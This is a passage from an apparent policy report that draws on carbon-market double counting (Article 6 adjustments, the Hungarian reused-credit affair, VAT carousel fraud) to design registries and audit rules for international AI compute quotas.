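Many programmes require developers to promise that they will not seek credits elsewhere. According to CCQI, Verra's standard bars them from claiming the same reduction under another programme. In 2014 Verra and the Climate Action Reserve, a US programme, also searched other programmes' records before issuing credits, while the Gold Standard searched only when it had cause for suspicion. The CDM required no such promise, and CCQI gave it zero points for that. The Open Carbon Protocol's *No Double Counting* sets a one-year ban for developers who knowingly break its rule and a permanent ban for a second breach. But a promise can be wrong if the signer doesn't know about another project, and Masbosques relied on the community's assurance that it had no other forest project.

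Serial numbers prevent someone from using the same credit twice, but two credits issued for one tonne have different numbers. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a credit's number identified the country, the project and the monitoring report, but not the place where emissions fell. For land projects, comparing locations is more useful. Cercarbono confirmed the overlap between the two Colombian projects by running their boundaries through a mapping tool it had recently developed. Comparing locations requires good records, and BeZero's staff had to digitise or correct about 600 boundaries by hand, some of them from pencil sketches.

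Shared databases are meant to let anyone make these comparisons across programmes. The World Bank, the Singapore government and the industry association IETA set up the Climate Action Data Trust in 2022. According to IETA (2024), registries voluntarily send it their data in a common format. The Trust's head told S&P Global (2023) that it would reflect what the registries hold and that ratings firms, NGOs or journalists could search it for double counting. The Trust does not look for duplicates itself, so it is a weaker safeguard than the EU's transaction log, which checks each transaction.

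Incomplete coverage is the other difficulty. *Welcoming Isometric and Cercarbono to OffsetsDB* (Badgley, Banihirwe and Martin, 2026) describes a public database, run by the non-profit CarbonPlan, that has covered seven registries and 2.6 billion credits since May 2026. The five original registries account for 98% of the market by some estimates. CarbonPlan had hoped to add three or four more, but other registries were less forthcoming. Even high coverage by volume leaves a gap, because a developer needs only one small registry outside the database to obtain a second set of credits. BioCarbon is not among the seven, so OffsetsDB still holds only half of the Colombian pair.

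### Two regulators and one data centre

A compute quota could run into the same problem with a jointly owned data centre. Suppose companies from countries A and B each own half of a site in A with 10,000 H100s, which could run for 87.6 million chip-hours a year. Each country issues units for the computing capacity it counts as its own. A counts the whole site because it is in A, and B counts the whole site because a B company is a co-owner. The owners receive 175.2 million units and can use at most half of them there. They could sell the rest or use them to run another 10,000 chips elsewhere. Each regulator's records would be in order, and the double counting would show up only if someone compared the two lists of sites.

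If the treaty had instead fixed each country's total in advance, total use would stay within the cap even if both regulators gave the site a full allocation, because each would have fewer units for everyone else. The danger is greatest where a formula determines how many units are issued, as in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, whose allocations rise with the computing a company reports. If a cloud company and its customer both reported the same work, both would earn allowances for it, so double reporting would increase the units that companies receive.

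As with biodiesel, a company that shipped a cluster from one country to another could collect a new allocation at the destination while the old one remained valid. To prevent this, the first country would have to close its entry for those chips before the second opened one.

As with biofuels, credits for efficiency would raise the question of who owns the saving. Suppose new software saves a cloud company ten million chip-hours a year. If one programme credits the company and another credits the software's developer, 20 million credits exist for ten million chip-hours saved. If the company is already under the cap, even one set of credits counts the saving twice, because the saving has also left the company with ten million spare units to sell. The EU's solution to the same problem with wind farms, cancelling one unit for every credit issued, would work here too.

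Safety work is harder to credit because it does not reduce computing. Even one credit would raise the total computing allowed, and a second for the same work would raise it further. Under Christoph's proposal, a developer's safeguards could halve the permits it needs for a run of 10^26 FLOP, to 5 × 10^25. If another programme credited the same safeguards with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer would need to buy only 3 × 10^25. Regulators could miss the duplication, since a safety test has no geographic coordinates to compare and a developer can describe it differently in two applications.

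Permits for building chips might be easier to issue than permits for using them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes *Plan A*, a scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap their total production of compute and sell tradable permits to build it. A factory makes each chip once, so a regulator could tie each permit to one chip's serial number. Two countries could still sell permits against the same share of the total unless a single body issued them all.

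Only the country where chips are located could issue permits to use them, whoever owns the site. That country would first enter the site and its chips in a register shared by all participants, which would reject any chip already entered. The check would have to be repeated each time a country issued permits, because a single check can go out of date, as the Colombian search had by the time the credits went on sale. Participants would also have to refuse permits from any authority outside the register, since the register can't reveal duplicates in records it doesn't hold.

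## Double claiming: two parties count the same unit

A seller can transfer a unit to a buyer and keep counting it towards its own limit while the buyer counts it too. This can happen even if the register rejects every duplicate and each tonne has only one unit.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, only industrialised countries had binding limits. If a German utility bought credits from a CDM project in India, India had no limit of its own to count the reduction towards. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, almost every country sets a target, called a nationally determined contribution. By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new ones, according to the *Draft text* (2026) from that month's talks under the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). The Carbon Offset Guide's *The Paris Agreement and corresponding adjustments* estimates that the pledges cover nearly 90% of global emissions. When a project cuts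 emissions in a country with a target, the reduction therefore usually shows up in that country's own figures, whoever bought the credits.

Countries took six years to agree on how to handle double claiming. In Katowice in 2018 they settled nearly all of the Paris rulebook except the chapter on carbon trading, and Schneider, Duan and colleagues (2019) describe competing views on double counting as a major roadblock in *Double counting and the Paris Agreement rulebook*. Brazil, a large potential seller, argued that host countries should not have to give up their claim to reductions credited by the new UN-run market. On the other side, the Environmental Defense Fund's handbook, *How to avoid double counting of emissions reductions*, cites the campaign group's own analysis that double claiming could wipe out the entire climate benefit of the national targets, though that would take far more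 trading than has happened so far.

### A sale of ten tonnes

Suppose two countries each have a target of 100 tonnes and would emit exactly that much. A project in the selling country cuts emissions by ten tonnes, and the buying country pays for the reduction and emits 110.

The remedy is a corresponding adjustment, a pair of bookkeeping entries. The seller raises its emissions balance by the ten tonnes it sold, and the buyer lowers its own by ten. Each country then compares its balance with its target.

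| Case | Seller emits | Seller's balance | Buyer emits | Buyer's balance | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Sale, only the buyer adjusts | 100 | 100 | 110 | 100 | 210 |
| Sale, both adjust | 90 | 100 | 110 | 100 | 200 |

In the middle row, the seller's inventory first fell to 90, ten tonnes below its target, so the government let other factories emit ten tonnes more. Both countries report that they met their targets, but the atmosphere receives ten tonnes more than the two targets allow.

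The seller's factories could still grow after the adjustment, but the seller's balance would then be 110 and everyone could see that it had missed its target. The Paris Agreement has no penalty for missing a target, so the protection depends on how much a government minds missing one in public.

Whether an adjustment works also depends on how demanding the seller's target is. If the seller had pledged only to stay below 120 tonnes, it could sell ten tonnes from a worthless project, emit 100, report a balance of 110 and still comply. Total emissions would be 210, even though every entry was recorded correctly. Streck, Bouchon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Double Claiming and Corresponding Adjustments* that the promise of an adjustment may be worth little to buyers when the host's target is unambitious, because the host can honour it without doing anything extra.

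### Targets for a single year

Some countries have a target for a single year, such as 2030, and no limit on earlier years. Suppose the seller's ten tonnes came from 2026. An adjustment entered in 2026 doesn't affect the 2030 balance, so the sale makes the seller's target no harder to reach.

The rules offer two ways around this. The Pacific Alliance (2023), a Latin American trade bloc, used them as an exercise for government officials. Under the trajectory method, the country publishes an indicative path for its emissions in each year up to 2030 and adjusts its balance annually against that path. Under the averaging method, it adds up all the tonnes it has sold, divides by the number of years in the period, and applies the average in the target year.

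Averaging works well for steady sales. A country that sells ten tonnes in each of ten years has an average of ten, and its 2030 balance rises by ten. A single sale of ten tonnes over the same period gives an average of one, so the seller has to make up only one tonne in 2030 for the ten that the buyer emitted. The trajectory method accounts for the single sale, but only if the country treats its path as binding and did not set it too high.

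Buyers with single-year targets create the opposite problem. A country that bought ten tonnes of credits a year for a decade and used them all in 2030 could emit 100 tonnes above its target that year. Averaging the purchases over the decade would limit the deduction to ten tonnes. The 2021 rules asked for methods that avoid double counting but left the details for later work.

### Reductions outside the target

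Some countries' targets leave out whole sectors, but the rules require an adjustment for units from those sectors too. If a target covers energy but not forests, a double claim on a forest project's ten tonnes seems impossible, because the country could never have counted them. The country must still add ten tonnes to its energy balance and cut its energy emissions by ten tonnes more than it had planned.

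Streck and colleagues describe this as making the host pay double, since it now takes two reductions of ten tonnes to back one sale of ten. EDF defends the rule as a way to keep countries moving towards economy-wide targets. If sales from uncovered sectors needed no adjustment, a government could earn money by leaving sectors out of its target. Both are right about the rule's effects. It puts an extra cost on poorer countries with partial targets, and it removes the gain from keeping a target narrow.

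### Authorisation withdrawn after the sale

A host country has to authorise the use of a reduction abroad before it makes an adjustment. Suppose it authorises and sells ten tonnes in 2026, then realises in 2028 that it will miss its own target without them. If it withdraws its authorisation and the buyer still uses the units, both count the same tonnes. If the withdrawal also cancels the buyer's right to use the units, there is no double claim, but the buyer has paid for units it can't use.

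IETA (2024) noted that a country could change or revoke an authorisation at any time, and until 2024 nothing in the guidance prevented this. The text tabled that year at the Baku climate conference (UNFCCC, 2024) protects units from such changes after their "first transfer", unless the countries involved have agreed different terms. Climate & Company's *COP29 Comprehensive Article 6 Debrief* (2024) adds that changes under those terms must not lead to double counting.

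The Baku rule protects a buyer only from the date of the first transfer. For units sold to another country, this means the first international transfer. For other uses, such as airline offsetting, the 2021 rules let the host choose between the date of authorisation, the date of issuance, and the date of use or cancellation. If the host chose use or cancellation, an airline that buys its units is not protected until it uses them.

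### What Article 6 requires

The rules come under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, which has two trading systems. Article 6.2 covers deals that countries arrange between themselves. Article 6.4 sets up a central crediting market, the successor to the CDM, with a UN supervisory body. The Glasgow conference adopted the main rules for both in 2021. Countries that trade must authorise the units, make corresponding adjustments and file reports for expert review. The conference settled the dispute over the central market by requiring a host country to adjust only for the units it authorises for another country's target or for airlines.

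Governments at the 2024 Baku conference tightened the rules on authorisations and asked for more information about each deal. They also told the UN secretariat to offer registry services to countries that lack their own.

Much of this system is still unfinished. The UNFCCC's *Implementation of the guidance on cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6* (2025) lists 17 initial reports, 39 trading arrangements and 14 authorisations on the UN's interim platform at the end of October 2025. Of the 61 countries that had responded to the secretariat's invitations, 38 wanted their own section of the UN registry and 27 wanted to link it to their own registry. The secretariat hoped to finish an interim registry by early 2026, but its developers only began work in January, according to a UN notice carried in United Earth's *A new era for climate technology to support developing countries*.

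Double claiming is most likely to be found by comparing the seller's entry with the buyer's. The secretariat is building a database to do this automatically. By late 2025 it had a tool that checks the structure of submissions and was about to start on checks of their substance. It also said it could not afford to begin buying the permanent platform. Nine countries had filed annual trading figures by September 2026.

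### What the reviewers found

The first expert reviews, in October 2024, covered reports from six countries. The secretariat published five of them seven months later, although the official timetable allows about four weeks. The sixth, on Suriname's plan to sell credits for forest protection, was still pending in September 2026.

Reviewers found inconsistencies in all five. No country gave enough information to show that its trades would not raise global emissions. The reviewers also found gaps in how countries explained their method of adjustment, the part most relevant to double claiming.

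Later reviews have not gone better. By September 2026, 24 countries had submitted initial reports, according to the UNFCCC's *Reports*, a running table of submissions. Reviewers had finished 16 reviews of 15 countries' reports and found inconsistencies every time. In all 11 of the newer reviews, they labelled the inconsistencies "significant", but the secretariat introduced such labels after a 2024 decision, so the stronger wording may not mean the reports were worse.

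An inconsistency is a missing or inadequate explanation, not a proven double claim. The reviewers could hardly prove one, because their mandate does not let them judge whether the credits are good or the information is credible. *A tick the box exercise?* (2026), by Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group critical of carbon trading, also notes that they cannot enforce corrections or impose penalties. In one of its examples, Switzerland completed a purchase of cookstove credits from Ghana in July 2025, but nine months later details of the project were available only on a Swiss website. The rules allow such delays because a country may wait for its next two-yearly report.

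Governments disagree about how serious the inconsistencies are. Some see them as early problems that will pass, while others see a structural failure and want stronger reviews now. At the 2025 conference in Belém, the second group proposed a programme to improve the reviews but failed to get it adopted. Argus Media reported that the final decision urged countries to fix the inconsistencies and asked the reviewers to explain them better. Countries can next revise the rules in 2028. Carbon Market Watch's *Bonn chance* (2026) reports that none of the countries in the latest batch of reviews had supplied the extra information agreed in Baku.

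The central market has issued its first credits. In October 2026, the Global Forest Coalition's *Open Letter to the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body* called on the body to suspend and investigate the issuance.

### Airlines

International flights fall outside national targets, so the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, runs a separate scheme called CORSIA. Airlines must buy and cancel credits to cover part of the growth in their emissions. An airline has no national emissions balance to adjust, so only the host country's adjustment prevents a double claim. For credits from 2021 onwards, airlines need a letter in which the host country authorises the use and promises to adjust its balance.

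Few governments have written those letters. ATC News' *CORSIA EEU Supply is Growing but not Fast Enough* (2026) reproduces figures from IATA, the airlines' trade association, showing that 42 letters covered about 72 million units by August 2026, including some that programmes had not yet issued. Airlines will need more than 200 million by January 2028 for the scheme's first phase, which runs from 2024 to 2026. The later estimate in CAPA's *IATA reports offsetting demand of up to 214m tonnes of CO2* would put the supply at about a third of what airlines need.

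The shortage suggests that host countries give something up when they promise to adjust, as they should if the adjustment has any force. Carbon Market Watch reports that Kenya refused to authorise credits of doubtful value because of the effect on its own climate goals. Other governments may lack the staff and systems to issue letters, and the totals are consistent with both explanations. Either way, a shortage creates pressure to loosen standards. *EU proposes removing additional CORSIA credit quality criteria for Phase 1* (Yadav, 2026) reported in July that the EU planned to drop the extra quality tests it had set for these credits.

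The letter is also only a promise to make the adjustment later, so ICAO's criteria require crediting programmes to have a procedure for replacing or compensating for units that a host country goes on to claim.

### Kyoto's limit on overselling

A seller can make every adjustment correctly and still sell reductions it needs for its own target. Delegates at Belém discussed this risk, according to the Oxford Smith School. The Kyoto Protocol guarded against it with the commitment period reserve.

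Each country with a Kyoto limit received a stock of units for a five-year period, one for each tonne it could emit, and could sell them to other countries. The reserve was a minimum holding that it could not sell. It was the lower of two amounts:

- 90% of the country's original stock
- five times the emissions in its most recently reviewed annual inventory

If a sale would have taken a country below its reserve, the UN's transaction log blocked it.

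A country with 500 units that emits 100 tonnes a year must keep a reserve of 450, because 90% of its stock (450) is less than five times its annual emissions (500). It can sell the other 50 units, though it will need them by the end of the period. The rule therefore allowed some overselling but limited it to a tenth of the stock. A country with the same stock that emits 60 tonnes a year has a reserve of 300 and can sell 200 units, all of which are spare if its emissions do not grow.

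The second test let countries with real surpluses trade freely, which exposed the reserve's main weakness. Russia and Ukraine had huge surpluses because their economies had shrunk after 1990, the base year for their emissions limits. The reserve protected a country's ability to comply with its limit, whether or not that limit was a good one, so it did not stop Russia and Ukraine from selling units that reflected no climate policy.

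Article 6 has no equivalent rule because Paris targets do not come with a stock of units that a country could hold back. A similar rule would have to cap each country's sales at the gap between its expected emissions and its target. That requires an emissions forecast, which the seller has an incentive to understate.

### Does a company's claim need an adjustment?

Many companies buy credits voluntarily so that they can call a product or business carbon neutral. No treaty counts those claims, and experts disagree about whether the host country should still give up its own claim to the reduction.

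Suppose a company emits ten tonnes and buys ten credits from a project in a country with a target of 100 tonnes. The project cuts the country's emissions from 100 tonnes to 90, and the government lets other sources emit ten tonnes more because the country will still meet its target. Global emissions are the same as they would have been without the credits, so the credits have not offset the company's emissions. The Carbon Offset Guide concludes that only an adjustment can guarantee that this does not happen.

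Opponents reply that companies and countries keep separate accounts, and that overlap between them is normal. A country reports the emissions within its borders and a company reports the emissions it is responsible for, so a factory's emissions already appear in both. The practical objections may matter more. Streck and colleagues set out the argument that requiring adjustments would burden poorer countries' administrations, deter investors who cannot be sure of getting an adjustment, and deprive those countries of private money for cutting emissions.

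The disagreement is about whether a government does less because a private project has done some of its work. Streck and colleagues found no studies showing that carbon markets discourage public policy, and no evidence that adjustments for voluntary credits do anything beyond cooling the market. If the host country's target is too loose to constrain it, the government would not have made the reduction itself, so an additional project does lower emissions. If the target is tight, the company's claim is probably false without an adjustment.

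One alternative is a "contribution claim", in which the company says it helped the country meet its target but doesn't claim to have cancelled its own emissions. This avoids a double claim without an adjustment, though many sellers fear that buyers will pay less for it. The parties could also split the reduction. *EU's double standards on double counting*, by the US-based policy institute IATP, describes the EU's suggestion that a project storing 100 tonnes might sell credits for 50 and leave the rest to the host country. IATP objects that the EU's own 2023 plans for certifying carbon removals would have let it count a removal towards its target while a company counted the same one.

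### One data centre and three states

The same dispute could arise over ordinary use under a compute quota, even if nobody sold a unit. Suppose a cloud company from state B owns a data centre in state A with 10,000 H100s, and a developer from state C rents all of it. Over a year, the chips run for 70 million chip-hours.

Each state has a reasonable case for counting those hours. A can inspect the site and cut off its power. B can regulate the company that controls the chips, and C can regulate the developer that decides what the chips compute.

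| Rule a state uses | A counts | B counts | C counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | 70 million | 0 | 0 |
| Nationality of the owner | 0 | 70 million | 0 |
| Nationality of the user | 0 | 0 | 70 million |

If all three states use the same rule, the total is 70 million chip-hours, whichever rule it is. If A counts by location, B by owner and C by user, the total is 210 million. If A counts by owner, B by user and C by location, the total is zero, and 70 million chip-hours are not counted against the quota even though no state has broken its own rule or filed a false figure.

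If each of three states picks one of three rules, there are 27 combinations. The chip-hours count once in 12 of them, twice in six, three times in one, and not at all in eight. The average is one, so an auditor who checked only the world total could miss the errors. If three states counted one site and none counted two others of the same size, the total would still be correct.

Counting the hours three times only wastes quota, while leaving them out lets total use exceed the cap. States would have a reason to leave them out. A state that hosts many foreign-owned data centres lowers its total by counting by owner, while a state whose companies own or rent chips abroad lowers its total by counting by location. If each state chose the rule that suited it, these hours would tend to go uncounted.

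US export controls already combine two of these tests, since the November rule on overseas data centres depends on both where the chips are and who uses them. That causes no accounting problem while one government applies both to decide on licences, but one would arise if several governments used different tests to fill in a shared ledger.

A treaty could avoid this by counting each chip-hour once, against the quota of the state where the chip is when it runs. The site's operator would surrender the unit from an account in that state. B and C could still collect information about their companies, but they would not add it to their own quota use. National carbon inventories work in much the same way, and a company's overlapping report doesn't distort them because nobody adds it to the national total.

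Location is the best basis for assigning compute to a country's quota because a data centre is hard to move or disguise. Ownership and customer identity are easier to change, since a cloud company can quickly put a site in the name of a foreign subsidiary and a developer can rent through an intermediary.

State A might reasonably object to spending its quota on a developer from C, in which case C could transfer units to A. Suppose A has a quota of 50 million chip-hours and C has 200 million. If C transfers 70 million to A, A has 120 million, C has 130 million, and the total is still 250 million. If A added the 70 million but C failed to deduct it, the two could use 320 million between them. Under Article 6, preventing this depends on two governments filing matching entries in separate ledgers. A single registry that moved the units would make both entries at once.

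The harder carbon cases would also arise in some form under compute quotas. A quota that applied only to 2030 would let a state sell its 2028 chip-hours without making its own quota harder to meet, so the limit would have to apply every year. A state that withdrew permission for a transfer could recover only unused units, because a chip-hour is gone once the chip has run. A state could also sell units that its own data centres needed. A reserve based on the previous year's measured use would limit that, provided the state had not added many chips since.

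The location rule has two weaknesses. It does not limit what one country's developers can do in total, since C's companies could rent spare capacity in every other participating state. World use would stay within the cap, but this would not satisfy a government that wanted to hold back a particular rival. Chips rented in a state outside the treaty would not count toward the cap at all. The rule also suits a quota on chip-hours better than a limit on the size of a training run. If a developer split one run between sites in two states, each host would count its own chips correctly, but neither would see the whole run. The hosts would have to record and share the user's identity, without counting the same chip-hours against anyone's quota twice.

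## Reuse: one unit used more than once

An allowance or credit should cover one tonne and then leave circulation permanently. Schneider and colleagues call using it again double use, and describe two countries each counting the same unit, or one country counting it in two different years. Safeguards against double issuance and double claiming don't prevent this, because nobody issues an extra unit and the seller may have given up its claim correctly.

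Ordinary dealings can look like reuse. A dozen traders may buy and sell an allowance before a factory surrenders it. A company may bank an unused allowance for a later year, or get one back after surrendering it by mistake. In April 2010 nine Hungarian installations surrendered more units than they needed to cover their emissions, and two of them asked the registry to reverse a mistaken transaction, according to the Hungarian environment ministry's report to parliament, *Jelentés* (Környezetvédelmi és Vízügyi Minisztérium, 2010). These dealings don't weaken the cap, provided the unit has not already covered emissions when its next holder uses it.

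### Why Hungary could sell used credits

In March 2010 the Hungarian government sold 793,000 CDM credits that Hungarian companies had already surrendered under the EU ETS. The fullest account is Andrew Smith's High Court judgment in *Deutsche Bank AG v Total Global Steel Ltd* (2012), which decided a dispute between two companies that later traded the credits.

The EU scheme let companies cover part of their emissions with CDM credits. When a company handed one in, the credit went into its government's account. Until 2007 the government had to cancel it. From 2008, EU governments had Kyoto limits and needed a Kyoto unit for every tonne their companies emitted. If the EU had still made governments cancel the credit, they would have needed a second unit for the same tonne. So the EU let them keep the credits companies handed in and count them towards their Kyoto limits.

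Any kind of Kyoto unit could cover the tonne. Hungary had a large surplus of assigned amount units, the units in its national Kyoto stock, because its heavy industry had been declining since the early 1990s. It could retire one of those and sell the CDM credit. By the end of 2010, Hungary had retired 49.6 million assigned amount units and no CDM credits, according to UNFCCC records. The swap was profitable because CDM credits traded at nearly €12, while Smith valued an assigned amount unit at €6 to €7.

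Hungary's sale was not reuse under Kyoto, because Hungary used one unit and sold another. It would have been reuse under the EU scheme if a second EU company had surrendered the same credit. For example, suppose a Hungarian plant covers ten tonnes of emissions with ten credits, and Hungary then sells those credits to a German plant. If the German plant surrenders them to cover its own emissions, the credits have been used twice.

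| | Tonnes emitted | Credits surrendered under the EU scheme | Kyoto units retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian plant | 10 | 10 | 10 assigned amount units |
| German plant | 10 | The same 10 | 10 credits |
| Total | 20 | 10, each used twice | 20 |

Every tonne has its own Kyoto unit, so the Kyoto accounts balance. But the two plants have emitted 20 tonnes beyond their allowances, backed by only ten tonnes of reductions, which is ten tonnes more than the EU cap permits.

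Neither the EU's directive nor its registry regulation stated whether a company could surrender a credit that another company had already used. The regulation listed the automatic checks for each transaction, and none of them covered reuse. Smith concluded in 2012 that the directive had always limited companies to using each credit once, but he inferred this from its purpose and structure.

### From Budapest to the Paris exchange

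Deutsche Bank's Budapest office first proposed the sale in November 2008, with a supporting legal opinion, and later offered to sell about 1.74 million used credits for a 6% commission. The bank withdrew in late 2009, apparently because it feared damage to the EU scheme and its own reputation.

On 18 December 2009 the European Commission added a check to its transaction log that stopped operators from surrendering a used credit. Hungary's ministry then decided to sell its used credits outside the EU. The ministry said a Commission official confirmed that EU law did not forbid the sale, but opposed it and asked Hungary to wait, if possible, until a ministers' meeting on 15 March. Hungary delivered the credits between 3 and 12 March.

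The buyer, Hungarian Energy Power, paid about €9.10 a credit, or 80% of the exchange price, under a contract stating that nobody could sell or use the credits in the EU scheme. It sold them to a British company, which sold them to one in Hong Kong, which sold them to Total Global Steel, a London commodity trader. Total Global Steel sold 492,000 to Deutsche Bank, which had originally proposed the scheme, and 301,000 to the broker MF Global.

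Deutsche Bank paid between €11.33 and €11.84 for each credit, close to the price of unused credits. On 8 March, Total Global Steel's managing director had told one of the bank's salespeople that the credits on offer had "been surrendered" and offset against assigned amount units. She replied that the swap made no sense to her, and two days later the bank started buying. Hungary had relied on a contract to keep the credits out of Europe, but the contract bound only the companies that signed it, and the registries still let the credits move.

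On 16 March a member of BlueNext, the Paris carbon exchange, told the ministry that it had bought 7,000 used credits there. BlueNext had no system for filtering them out, and it kept its account for CDM credits in Switzerland, outside the EU. BlueNext traced the credits to two of its members, who had bought them privately from Total Global Steel. One replaced its credits with unused ones. The other refused, and by then its credits had passed to ten more members.

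### Prices, trading and the new rules

BlueNext suspended spot trading in credits (sales for immediate delivery) from 17 to 22 March. Exchanges in Oslo and London stopped trading for a few hours until they had checked that they held no used credits. The Commission stopped companies from surrendering any CDM credits from 18 March, except between 19 April and 1 May, so that they could meet the annual deadline.

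The price of an unused credit fell about 3%, from €11.91 on 9 March to €11.56 on 18 March, then rose to €14.27 by the end of April. Sartor (2011), in *Closing the door to fraud in the EU ETS*, points out that trading in futures, about 80% of the market's daily transactions, never stopped. The used credits lost most of their value. Smith valued them at €3.25 on 22 March, compared with €11.75 for an unused credit, and awarded Deutsche Bank €4.18 million in damages.

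The December check protected the EU cap. Smith accepted the Commission's evidence that it worked, so the credits could circulate in Europe but nobody could surrender them again. Without the check, the harm could have been much greater, because the trade press reported that eleven countries, including Hungary, had almost 62 million surrendered credits in their accounts, nearly 80 times the number that Hungary sold.

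From 19 April the Commission also blocked transfers of used credits to any account except a retirement account, from which nobody can sell them. Governments could keep the credits or retire them. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 920/2010* wrote the ban into law that October. Hungary had ended its contract on 8 April with about 950,000 credits unsold. When Smith gave judgment in May 2012, he had no evidence that any other EU government had sold used credits, though Lithuania had apparently considered it. EU installations stopped using international credits after 2020, which made this kind of reuse impossible.

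### Serial numbers, transaction logs and cancellation

Every Kyoto unit had a serial number, which made reuse traceable. The Commission had published the numbers of all surrendered credits, and Hungary posted the list on its own website after the sale. But a buyer has to look up a unit's number to learn whether anyone has used the unit. Traders normally treat credits of the same type as interchangeable, and even BlueNext did not compare its credits with the list. Serial numbers also fail if one scheme replaces another's unit with a new one of its own, because the new number does not show the old unit's history.

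A transaction log makes the comparison automatic. An EU account holder who wanted to move a credit applied to the national registry, which sent the request to Kyoto's International Transaction Log, which checked it against the Kyoto rules. If it passed, the EU's log checked it against EU rules, and the transfer went through only if it passed that check too. The same steps applied to sales between traders and to surrender.

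A log can enforce only the rules that its operators have programmed into it. The Kyoto log did not block Hungary's sale, because Kyoto allowed it. Until December 2009, the EU log would have accepted a used credit. Operators also need legal authority for each check. Smith found that if EU law had allowed companies to reuse credits, the Commission's check would have been unlawful, however sensible it was. A log also cannot enforce a private promise about where a buyer will resell credits.

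Permanent cancellation moves a unit into an account it cannot leave, so nobody can sell it, whatever later buyers know or promise. Hungary's credits had gone into an ordinary government account, so the government could still sell them after companies had used them. But cancellation takes effect only in the ledger that records it. If a second registry has its own copy of the unit, or recognises a certificate for it, the unit remains usable there.

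A unit used in one scheme and resold in another is the hardest case, because each scheme may be following its own rules. ENN, an environmental news site, reported in March 2010 that a Japanese environment official saw no problem with companies using Hungary's credits for their voluntary targets. A Hungarian company and a Japanese one could both have relied on the same reduction without breaking any rule. Smith thought the Swiss and New Zealand schemes would have refused the credits, partly because both countries hoped to link their schemes with the EU's. That protection depends on the people running each scheme caring what the others think of them. The EU's block on transfers out of government accounts was more reliable, because it stopped used credits before they could reach another scheme.

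### Reusing a compute permit

Suppose two countries, A and B, run separate registries under a compute quota and accept each other's permits. A developer holds permits for 10^25 FLOP and surrenders them in A for a training run. Before the registries exchange records, the developer presents the same permits in B for another run of the same size. It has now used 2 × 10^25 FLOP on permits for half that amount, though neither registry's own records show a discrepancy.

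To prevent this, each permit would have to exist in only one registry at a time, and a shared log would have to approve every transfer and surrender before it took effect. The log would lock a permit as soon as anyone asked to use it, so that two requests made in the same minute could not both succeed. Surrender in any registry would cancel the permit in all of them. The permits should also come in small, indivisible units. Otherwise, a developer with one permit for 10^25 FLOP could complete a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP and claim the remainder in two places.

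A quota with separate limits for states and companies could repeat the Hungarian case more exactly. Suppose state A belongs to a bloc that caps companies' computing below what its members' treaty quotas would allow. A company in A surrenders imported permits for ten million chip-hours. The government covers that use from its spare national quota and sells the permits to a company elsewhere in the bloc. The treaty total still holds, but the same permits have effectively raised the bloc's cap twice. The remedy is to count the company's surrender towards the state's limit as well, and to cancel the permits at once. The state would then not need a second set of units for the same computing, and would have no permits left to resell.

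### A refund for a run that finished

Developers might have to surrender permits before a training run starts, and some would then need refunds. The EU scheme mostly avoids this because companies surrender allowances only after the year ends, so a refund there just corrects a clerical mistake.

Suppose a developer surrenders permits for 10^25 FLOP, reports that the run crashed a fifth of the way through, and gets back permits for 8 × 10^24. In fact the run finished, and the developer keeps the model and uses the returned permits for another run. It has performed 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP on permits for 10^25. The fraud would not show up in the serial numbers or the log, because the registry itself put the permits back into circulation. The false report breaks the first link in the chain, between true and measured use, and the refund lets the developer reuse the permits.

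The registry could avoid refunds by locking the permits at the start of the run and cancelling only enough to cover measured use at the end. It would release the rest only after an auditor had confirmed, from evidence other than the developer's report, that the chips had stopped or moved to work covered by other permits. A run that really did crash would still use up permits for the fifth that it completed, since the chips did that work whether or not it produced a useful model. If the developer later resumed from a saved copy, it would need permits only for the remaining computing.

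### One usage log and two auditors

Developers could also reuse the evidence that they have surrendered enough permits. Suppose a developer runs one data centre in country A and one in country B, and each uses four million chip-hours. The developer surrenders only four million permits and sends the same usage log and receipt to an auditor in each country. Both auditors find four million chip-hours and four million permits, although the developer has used eight million chip-hours in total.

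Two auditors can legitimately receive the same log, since the host state and the developer's home state might both want to examine the same site. The rule should therefore govern what each log covers, not how many auditors receive it. Each log would list the serial number of every chip and the hours it ran, and each surrender receipt would identify the log it covers. Auditors would file both in a shared register, which would reject any receipt already used for another log and any chip-hour already listed in one.

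A check for identical files would be too weak, because a developer could change one line. The developer could also replace the chip numbers with those of the chips in B, so that the logs no longer overlapped. But the receipt would still be for the log from A, so the developer would have to surrender another four million permits for B or declare fewer hours there.

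## Stolen allowances and tax fraud

Theft and tax fraud leave the cap intact, unlike reuse, double claiming and double issuance. But tax fraud cost European governments billions of euros, and a few thefts closed the EU's registries for up to three months.

### How a carousel takes tax

Value added tax (VAT) is a sales tax that businesses collect in stages. Each business charges VAT on what it sells, reclaims the VAT it paid on what it bought, and pays the difference to the treasury. In 2008 many EU countries charged VAT on allowances sold within their borders, but sales from one EU country to another were VAT-free. A trader could buy allowances abroad without VAT, resell them at home with VAT added, and disappear before paying the tax. Investigators call this missing trader fraud. In a carousel, a group of traders then sells the allowances back across the border and repeats the fraud.

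Criminals had long committed this tax fraud with mobile phones and computer chips, which are small and valuable. Nield and Pereira (2011) explain in *Fraud on the European Union Emissions Trading Scheme* that allowances were even better suited to it. Allowances need no shipping, and a sale on the BlueNext exchange in Paris took about 15 minutes.

Suppose an allowance costs €12.50, roughly the price in May 2009, and VAT is 20%. A seller abroad sells 100,000 allowances to the missing trader for €1.25 million. The missing trader resells them to a go-between for €1.2 million plus €240,000 in VAT. The go-between, which may not know about the fraud, sells them to an exporter for €1.21 million plus €242,000 in VAT. The exporter sells them back to the seller abroad for €1.22 million, with no VAT, and asks the treasury to refund the €242,000 it paid.

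| | Paid for allowances, with VAT | Received for allowances, with VAT | Settled with the treasury | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller abroad | €1,220,000 | €1,250,000 | Nothing | +€30,000 |
| Missing trader | €1,250,000 | €1,440,000 | Owes €240,000, pays nothing | +€190,000 |
| Go-between | €1,440,000 | €1,452,000 | Pays €2,000 | +€10,000 |
| Exporter | €1,452,000 | €1,220,000 | Receives €242,000 | +€10,000 |
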